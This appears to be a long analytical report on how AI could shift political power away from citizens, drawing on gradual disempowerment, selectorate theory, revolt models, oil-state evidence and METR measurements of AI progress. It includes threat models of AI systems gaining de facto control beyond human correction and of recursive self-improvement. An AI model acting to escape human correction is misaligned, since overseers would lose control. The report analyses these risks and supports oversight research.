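Fear of sabotage might also encourage a government to hide its project, spread it over many sites and limit the number of people who know about it. These measures would make the project harder for foreign spies to reach, but also harder for the country's own legislature, courts and auditors to oversee, which would make a plot like Reeves's easier to carry out.

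## Could institutions come to answer only to whoever controls the AI?

Even without a coup, a government could stop serving the public. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, do the country's work, staff its army and offices, and mostly obey the law without being forced. If AI could do most of this instead, rulers would have less reason to care what citizens want. The evidence for this worry is strongest for dictatorships. Established democracies have some protection, because people don't need a job to vote or go to court, but this protection has never been tested in a democracy that could run without its people's work.

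### Why states serve their citizens

Even a selfish ruler can have reasons to make people better off. The economist Mancur Olson compared early rulers to bandits. A bandit who moves from village to village takes everything he can carry, but one who settles in a village does better by taking only part of each harvest and helping the villagers grow more, because he will collect a share again next year.

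Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler takes 30% of everything the country produces. A school that costs 10 and raises output by 50 earns the ruler 15, so the ruler gains 5 by building it. If AI did most of the work and the same school raised output by only 20, it would earn the ruler 6. The ruler would lose 4 by building it and so would not build it, even though the school would still be worth twice its cost to the country.

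*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have depended on their citizens for much more than tax. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers to compete with other countries and fight wars, which encouraged them to open schools and extend political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and both became democracies after about two generations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its police, and they can refuse orders.

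A ruler who needs people's work can still treat them badly. In the late nineteenth century, King Leopold II of Belgium needed Congolese workers to collect rubber, and his private army forced them to do it with extreme brutality. Dependence gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, for example by striking or leaving.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces the human work that both depended on. It can happen without a plot or a rebellious AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the state through taxes, the security forces and the law.

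Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If AI did a large share of the work, more revenue would come from AI profits, and budgets would depend less on educated, healthy workers. But this would not automatically make a government rich. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, starting from the gap between taxes on labour and capital there. In the model, automation raises tax revenue by less than it raises output. It is also unlikely to ease pressure on budgets, because public services need many workers and cost more as wages grow.

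A government's revenue can grow while the share that comes from workers shrinks. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, and workers earn 60 of a national income of 100. The government collects 24 from wages and 8 from profits. If AI raises national income to 150 but workers earn only 45 of it, the government collects 18 from wages and 21 from profits. Its revenue has grown by 22%, but the share that comes from wages has fallen from 75% to 46%. The government depends on its workers less than before, but still too much to neglect them.

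Police and soldiers limit a government because they can refuse orders, and because they can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it mistreats the people they come from. Automated weapons and surveillance could weaken both limits. A government that could predict protests might also break them up before they grew. These changes would make a sudden coup easier, and would also let an ordinary government stop worrying about unrest.

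Human officials and judges now use some discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually draft laws, interpret them and even decide cases, and that the law could become too complex for people to use by themselves. This is less certain than the effect on taxes, because AI can also explain the law to people who can't afford a lawyer.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt AI throughout their institutions. It could make offices cheaper to run and armies stronger, and a country that refused it might fall behind its rivals. As long as someone could control them, AI officials would not take bribes, build their own followings or object on principle. Crime might fall and public services might improve, so voters could welcome each change.

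Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They also expect a loss of influence in one area to spread to others. For example, AI companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and friendlier laws would then make them wealthier.

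In a milder scenario, people would live well and elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities. The milder scenario could look like success for years, which would make it hard to build support for reversing it.

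### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, focused on incentives. They think states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. AI that could do any job would remove the financial reason, leaving only political pressure to protect people.

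Drago and Laine compare this future to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that does not depend on its citizens' work. Many such states treat their people worse than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do that work, and it would keep improving.

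A common reply is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that teachers might have no one to pay them, since parents without wages couldn't and a state with no use for educated workers might not. This argument is stronger for a dictatorship than for a democracy, where parents could vote for a party that promised to fund schools.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, is mainly about humanity's collective position, not the gap between rich and poor. It counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. A country could therefore share its money fairly equally and still have the problem if its institutions needed data centres more than they needed people.

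Drago and Laine cite ancient history as support. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have weapons made of it, and they held power. Iron was common enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. The comparison has limits, since Assyria armed large forces with iron and kings still ruled it. Drago and Laine acknowledge that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time.

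### Paying the winning coalition

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, explains more exactly when rulers serve the public. It assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. The winning coalition is the group whose support a ruler must keep, and the selectorate is everyone with a chance of joining that group. When King Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope, according to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). In a modern democracy, the selectorate is everyone who can vote.

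Suppose a ruler can either divide a budget of 100 equally among the members of a winning coalition or spend it on clean water worth 1 to every person in the country. Members of a coalition of 10 would prefer the money, since each would get 10, but members of a coalition of 1,000 would prefer the water, since each would get only 0.1 in cash. The two options are equally good for members of a coalition of 100.

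Now suppose the coalition of 1,000 consists of officers and officials, and AI replaces 950 of them. The ruler can pay the remaining 50 2 each, which they prefer to the water. Everyone else loses the water, although the budget is the same and the ruler is no more selfish than before.

A small coalition also tends to be more loyal, because a supporter who backs a challenger is less likely to get a place in the next coalition. If 10,000 people compete equally for places, each has a 10% chance when there are 1,000 places and a 0.5% chance when there are 50. But this assumes a ruler can easily replace supporters. The few engineers and executives who control the AI might be very hard to replace, so they could demand most of the budget or take power themselves.

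In democracies, however, the winning coalition consists of voters. People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, so automation alone doesn't change the coalition's size. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a leader who cared only about staying in office would choose rigged elections in which everyone can vote, because these combine a large selectorate with a small coalition. On this theory, AI threatens a democracy if it helps a leader move to that system.

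The source of a government's money affects how easily its leader can suppress freedoms that threaten their rule. A free press and freedom of assembly help people organise protests, but they also help people do business. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore loses revenue by suppressing these freedoms, while one who relies on oil or foreign aid loses little. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this theory in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, using data on how long leaders stayed in office. For leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk of removal, and extra oil income of that size cut it by about 20%. For leaders with large coalitions, such revenue made no detectable difference. The oil result is less secure, because it lost statistical significance when they included foreign aid.

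In the theory that Smith (2023) summarises, leaders who mainly fear a mass uprising widen their coalitions, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink them. If AI made uprisings hopeless but left a ruler afraid of the people who run the AI, the ruler would have reason to rely on even fewer people.

### When does revolt pay?

People without a vote can still threaten to revolt. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this threat may force a rich elite to grant democracy. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), derive the condition under which citizens would revolt in a basic version of the model.

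Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and µ the share that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, the citizens get 1 − θ. In this model a revolt always succeeds, and the citizens then share what is left, 1 − µ. They therefore gain by revolting when 1 − µ is greater than 1 − θ, or θ > µ. For example, if national income is 100 and the rich get 40, the citizens have 60 without a revolt, 70 after a revolt that destroys 30, and 50 after one that destroys 50.

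The value of µ depends on how well citizens can act together. When they can't organise, µ is 1, meaning a revolt would leave nothing to share. The citizens therefore don't revolt, and the elite has no need to share its income.

One way to add automated policing to the model is to suppose that a revolt succeeds only with probability s, and that citizens have nothing after a failed one. Revolting then gives citizens a higher expected income when s × (1 − µ) is greater than 1 − θ. The table uses invented numbers, with a national income of 100.

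| Situation | Income of the rich | Loss from revolt | Chance of success | Citizens' income without revolt | Expected income from revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated policing | 40 | 30 | 100% | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| Automated policing | 40 | 30 | 20% | 60 | 14 | No |
| Automated policing, and AI replaces most wages | 90 | 30 | 20% | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Stronger policing, and AI replaces most wages | 90 | 30 | 10% | 10 | 7 | No |

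AI could therefore give citizens more reason to revolt, by taking their wages, but less chance of success, by strengthening the police. To prevent a revolt, the elite must leave citizens at least the income they could expect from revolting. That expected income falls from 70 without automated policing to 14 with it, and to 7 when the policing is stronger. After AI had replaced most wages, an elite with a 20% risk of defeat in a revolt could prevent one by raising citizens' income from 10 to 14.

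This calculation assumes that citizens trust the elite to keep paying. In Acemoglu's model they have reason to doubt this, because the elite can promise to share its wealth when revolt threatens and break the promise once the threat passes. Citizens who foresee this may revolt however much the elite offers today. Giving them the vote can prevent a revolt because the right to vote is harder to take back than a promise of payment. If automated policing ended the threat for good, a dictatorship would never need to offer the vote. An elite in an existing democracy would also have less to fear from abolishing elections, although the basic model excludes this possibility by treating democracy as permanent.

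### The evidence from oil states

Oil states offer the closest historical test, because their rulers have had large incomes that depended little on most citizens' work. Ross's research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The review also linked oil to violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

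Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion about democracy. In the version published in 2011, they argued that most earlier studies compared different countries and so could be biased by lasting differences between them. For example, long-standing weak institutions might both keep a country dependent on oil, by stopping other industries from growing, and help a dictator stay in power. Oil would then appear to have caused the dictatorship when it had not. Haber and Menaldo instead followed changes within each country over time, and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy or make transitions to it less complete.

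Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined the same data, which go back to 1800, in *The Big Oil Change*. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries captured them during the 1970s. This explanation fits the theory that rulers grow stronger when their income doesn't come from taxpayers. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of the resource curse since 2001 (Ross, 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*), but a theory that explains an exception after the fact still deserves less confidence than one that predicted it.

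If Andersen and Ross are right, AI's effect on a government will depend on who receives the profits. Most countries have no frontier developer, so much of the profit from automating their work could go abroad, as oil profits once did. Their governments would collect less tax on wages and have no AI profits to replace it, leaving them poorer but still dependent on what their citizens earned.

Dictators have also used similar amounts of oil money very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had slightly over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, lists Oman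 among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt led the rulers of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers who share wealth out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could end that fear. In the revolt condition, Oman's people did well while s was high, and AI might lower s.

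Norway is the best-known country to have escaped the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that non-tax revenue did not help leaders with large coalitions stay in office.

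These findings are good evidence that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but weaker evidence that it could survive AI. Oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults still work, pay taxes and could be called on to defend the country. An AI system able to replace them would remove supports for democracy that oil left in place.

### Votes, pensions and rival owners

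People would keep their legal rights even if AI took all their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is far more pessimistic about democratic control of AI, because fair elections already coexist with great inequalities of wealth and power. The dispute over Gilens and Page's research is about how much this inequality affects US policy. But people with less influence still have some, and elected governments have introduced progressive taxes and broken up monopolies in very unequal societies.

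Election results and court orders have force only because officials, police and soldiers carry them out. If AI systems did those jobs, enforcement would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. Systems that refused any order a court had blocked might protect the constitution more reliably than nervous officials do, but if they obeyed only the president, the president could ignore courts and elections. Automation could therefore strengthen or weaken the rule of law, depending on who sets the systems' rules and who can change them.

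Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. In many rich democracies they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But they live among workers who have parents to support and expect to retire themselves, and the state still needs those workers. The citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are a closer comparison to people whose work is done by AI, since foreigners do most of the work there. They live comfortably on oil and gas money but can't vote their rulers out. Many people would accept that life, though it would last only as long as the rulers chose to pay for it.

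Competition between the owners of AI could also protect the public. If many companies sold similar systems, prices would fall and customers would get much of the benefit. *How to Count AIs* treats the question of who would gain as a hard economic problem, and cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's paper "AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly". But low prices help only people who have some money. Competition could also speed up the loss of jobs, because a company that kept its human workers would have higher costs than its rivals.

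Competition may have greater political benefits, because rivals need allies. Rich people who are fighting each other will court the public as long as votes decide who wins. Britain's Conservatives extended the vote to many working men in 1867 partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. In 2026, AI donors who disagreed about regulation competed for American voters.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) makes a hopeful case that AI could strengthen citizens. Self-government takes time, and people elect representatives partly because they have jobs to do. If machines did those jobs, people would have time to take part in politics themselves, though that time would go "wherever the surrounding institutions send it". Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests in debates too fast for people to follow. Such tools could make citizens much better informed and organised,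 but they would still give citizens less leverage than work does, because a government can ignore a good argument more easily than a strike by its tax collectors.

Great wealth might make a loss of influence easier to bear. In the case where AI has replaced most wages and a revolt has a 20% chance of success, if AI also made the economy ten times larger and the proportions stayed the same, the threat of revolt would secure the citizens 140, more than twice the 60 they had before automation. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would help, but distrust any arrangement in which people have no power. Their distrust is consistent with the formula, since the threat would secure nothing if the chance of a successful revolt fell to zero, however rich the country became.

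### Companies, leaders or the AI itself

If citizens lost power, it could go to a few companies, a head of government or the AI systems themselves, and each case would begin differently.

| Who gains control | How it would happen | A sign that it had begun | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The state comes to depend on their taxes and their systems | The government gives way in a dispute because it can't manage without a company | The government enforces its orders or changes supplier |
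| A head of government | AI replaces officials, police and soldiers who could refuse orders | AI systems carry out an order that officials had refused or a court had blocked | Courts and legislators can inspect the systems and stop them |
| AI systems | Companies and officials leave more and more decisions to AI | Nobody, including the owner, can reverse a decision in practice | People regularly find the AI's mistakes and correct them |

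Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They think a move towards the pattern of resource-rich states would show that the curse had begun. Mining supplies about a third of government revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Such a change would show that the state needed its citizens less, but not that it answered to AI companies. A government that collects most of its money from those companies may still control them, as Saudi Arabia's rulers control its oil company.

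Disputes between governments and AI companies are better evidence of who is in charge. Anthropic obeyed the June export order, and the Pentagon decided to drop Claude. Neither looks like a government taking orders from an AI company. It would be harder to see a company's influence if it kept laws from being proposed at all.

Press freedom is a useful sign of whether a head of government still depends on the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory implies that a ruler who needs taxes will lose revenue by silencing the press and banning protests. If a government did both and its revenue kept growing because of AI, that deterrent would be gone. Researchers could also count how many people must cooperate for the police or army to carry out a large operation. A fall from thousands to a few dozen would mean that the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power,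 had shrunk, even if elections went on as usual. In 2026 the US military still relied on more than a million people in uniform.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of the AI systems' own influence. One is AI's share of GDP, which they would count separately from the shares of labour and capital. Others include the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. All of these could rise because AI was doing useful work under human control, so they need to be paired with a test of whether people can still take decisions back.

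Suppose officials overrule 5% of an AI system's decisions one year and 1% the next. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by planting errors in 100 cases and counting how many the officials catch. Catching 90 would suggest that the system had improved, while catching only 10 would mean that the AI was making the decisions, even if the law gave that power to the officials.

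## How much depends on when governments act?

To protect the public from dangerous AI, a government has to act before serious harm becomes possible and while citizens and legislatures still have leverage over whoever controls the systems. It can meet one of these deadlines and miss the other. How long it has depends on how fast AI improves. Forecasters disagree about that pace, and companies keep some information about it secret.

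### Two deadlines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI could cause serious harm from month 12, and that citizens would lose most of their leverage by month 36.

| Government | What it does | Harm deadline (month 12) | Leverage deadline (month 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Puts all advanced systems under the president in month 10, and passes an oversight law in month 40 | Met | Missed |
| B | Passes safety rules in month 18, and lets courts and the legislature inspect and stop the systems from month 30 | Missed | Met |

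Government A prevents the harm, but when its legislature tries to supervise the president's systems in month 40, the president no longer needs the legislature's cooperation and can ignore it. Government B leaves people exposed for six months, but voters can still remove the officials who were slow. B's mistake is the better one if the country can survive the harm. If the harm is extinction, no voters will be left to remove those officials.

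Meeting the first deadline can also bring the second closer. For example, Government A's emergency measure gave one office control of every advanced system, which probably left its citizens less time before the second deadline.

Governments have a different deadline for each danger. OpenAI declared in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, so the deadline for acting on cyberattacks may already have passed. Anthropic's models have not reached the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Leverage would probably fade over several years, and people might notice only once it was gone.

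### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon indicates how hard those tasks are rather than how long an agent works on them.

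The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives a more recent figure of every four months.

The horizon is an imperfect guide to danger, partly because it varies widely between kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In January METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by sight. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If all these horizons double every four months, a 40-fold gap amounts to 21 months of progress and a 100-fold gap to 27. Governments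 may therefore have much less time to act on hacking than on robots.

The required reliability also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At a four-month doubling time, closing that gap would take about 14 months. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need high reliability, but repetition helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks has a 50% chance, five attempts would complete about 66% of all the tasks, compared with 97% if every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt.

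METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it introduced in January, because only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a spread of about 15 months of progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

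### Doublings during a response lag

If a delay lasts n doubling times, the horizon grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. The table applies this to delays from 2026 and to two of the historical cases, at both the recent and older rates.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 4 months | Growth | Doublings at 7 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days to report | 4 | 1.0 | 2× | 0.6 | 1.5× |
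| Thalidomide's withdrawal to the US drug law | 11 | 2.8 | 7× | 1.6 | 3× |
| Signing of Illinois's SB 315 to its first audit year | 18 | 4.5 | 23× | 2.6 | 6× |
| Passage of the EU's AI Act to its enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 24 | 6.0 | 64× | 3.4 | 11× |
| Discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol | 28 | 7.0 | 128× | 4.0 | 16× |

The delays in the Illinois, EU and Super Intelligence Force rows each cover only part of the time a government would take to respond. The Force's report will not be binding, so any new rule would take more time beyond its 120 days.

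If models can do 16-hour tasks when a governor signs a law like SB 315, by the first audit year they will be able to do tasks of about nine working weeks if the length of task they can do doubles every four months, or a little over two working weeks if it doubles every seven. An auditor trained on the models available at signing would be much further out of date in the first case.

An error in the starting point changes the forecast less than an error in the growth rate. METR (2026) suggested in March that noise in its estimates of task length might mean the best models' horizons were about 30% shorter, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% error moves every later date by only two months. But a 23-fold increase takes 18 months at that rate and 31.5 months if horizons double every seven months.

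A model may become dangerous all at once, when it can complete the last step of an attack, or gain years' worth of ability in a field where it can do little harm. A 23-fold longer time horizon therefore doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous. Growth in the time horizon may also slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a steeper curve, but growth that later levels off can also look exponential at first.

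### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily steer a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have limited cars in 1910, but few people then foresaw smog or suburbs too spread out to leave on foot.

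AI may be a worse case, because waiting is not guaranteed to bring better understanding. The models are getting harder to test, and companies withhold some of the best evidence. A government that waits may learn little and lose its ability to influence how AI develops.

Acting too early is also risky. A legislature may write the wrong rule, particularly if it builds a temporary measurement into law. For example, it would have been unclear whether a law that took effect at a time horizon of 16 hours covered Claude Opus 4.6. Early rules can also entrench the leading companies, which know enough to influence the drafting. A government that takes control of AI before anyone has worked out how to supervise it may create the concentration of power that it should have prevented.

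Even well-informed people can change their minds quickly about what needs regulating. During its 11-week investigation, METR changed its view of what might slow AI research at Anthropic several times as it learned more details. A law based on its September view might have targeted the wrong bottleneck by November.

Acting too late risks lock-in, in which people depend on a system so much that withdrawing it seems too disruptive to consider. That dependence can develop quickly, as it has among OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey that asked them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The survey posed a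 hypothetical trade to people who build the product, so other workplaces may be less attached to it. But a hospital or army that was as attached to its AI would strongly resist an order to switch it off.

Waiting can also leave people worse off for a long time, even if the economy eventually adjusts. *Position*, the paper in favour of taxing AI use, notes that British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker grew rapidly. New jobs came too late for many of the weavers whom power looms had replaced.

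### Must a tax on AI come first?

*Position* also argues most clearly that the leverage deadline exists. It proposes a "token tax", a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. At 10%, an AI provider would owe 10 cents per dollar billed. Countries would collect the tax where customers use AI, so those without a frontier developer would also receive revenue. Cloud companies would count the tokens, because AI providers could understate them.

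The paper argues that as AI replaces citizens' work, governments have less reason to protect them, so legislatures should pass the tax before governments "lose all incentives to do so".

The paper borrows a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

maximum = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. The decline is gradual, so no year is obviously the last chance to act.

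The argument is stronger about spending than about tax. A ruler who has stopped caring about citizens would still want money, and AI companies would be an obvious source, but the ruler would have less reason to spend it on the public. A tax on AI tokens could even help a government manage without its citizens' work, as oil revenue does.

Passing a law early also helps only if the law survives. A legislature that no longer has any reason to pass a tax has little reason to keep it. But political actors who can block repeal can protect an existing law, and an income paid directly to every adult would have millions of defenders while voting still mattered. A legislature therefore needs to settle early who receives the money and how hard it is to take away, but it can set the tax rate later.

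### Secrecy delays the start

A government can't respond to a system it doesn't know about, and companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the data covered three recent unreleased models and that Anthropic had finished training the first in July. METR published its findings on 5 November, so the public learned about that model between three and four months after Anthropic had it, a delay of nearly one doubling time.

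Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR later estimated 1.9 times because it included unreleased models.

Secret use of a model adds to the response lag. If a company uses a model privately for four months before an 18-month legislative process begins, the total delay is 22 months. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 45-fold over 22 months, compared with 23-fold over 18 months.

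Outsiders have not been able to rely on company reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR later found that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

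Outsiders have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

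McCandlish has a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from Congress, which could read the full report of about 100 pages in confidence. Democrats will be able to subpoena it from January. Wiblin suggests that lawmakers also require companies to state under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. He thinks China may be stealing model weights from US companies, which would give it more access to frontier models than the US government has. If so, secrecy is delaying the US government more than the Chinese government.

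### Will AI automate AI research?

The most important forecast for both deadlines is when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. Faster research would make other dangerous abilities appear sooner, and could leave legislators responding to models that companies had already replaced.

METR concluded in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with wide uncertainty. Researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident that it had understood all the bottlenecks.

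The estimate could be wrong in either direction, according to Infobae. The underlying index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could accelerate further.

Some forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated very soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. He cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland said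 he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

These forecasters can point to a recent success. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But a target is different from a prediction, and one year's trend at one company is a weak basis for predicting a date.

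Others think AI is improving much more slowly at real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks. He finds that the length of real work tasks agents could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, because it has released less.

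Progress is uneven, according to OpenAI's own figures. In October, its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

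METR's 20 November update also gives the slower view some support. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

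Naam makes a stronger case about what agents can do now than about how quickly they are improving. Between March and October, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. In both months, success was about 10 points lower on tasks twice as long, so a rise of 22 or 23 points suggests that agents could handle tasks roughly four times as long at the same success rate. That is two doublings in seven months, close to the recent rate on METR's chart. The calculation is crude, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Naam's evidence also concerns a higher success rate over a shorter period, so Naam and METR could both be right.

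The disagreement depends partly on what share of research AI can take over. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

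Even a real twelvefold gain might only double the overall pace. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 of the original time, or about half. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the job would be done only 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, AI would have to take over the rest, which probably includes deciding what to study and judging whether results mean anything. The November tests suggest that models were still poor at such work.

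### What changes if progress is fast or slow?

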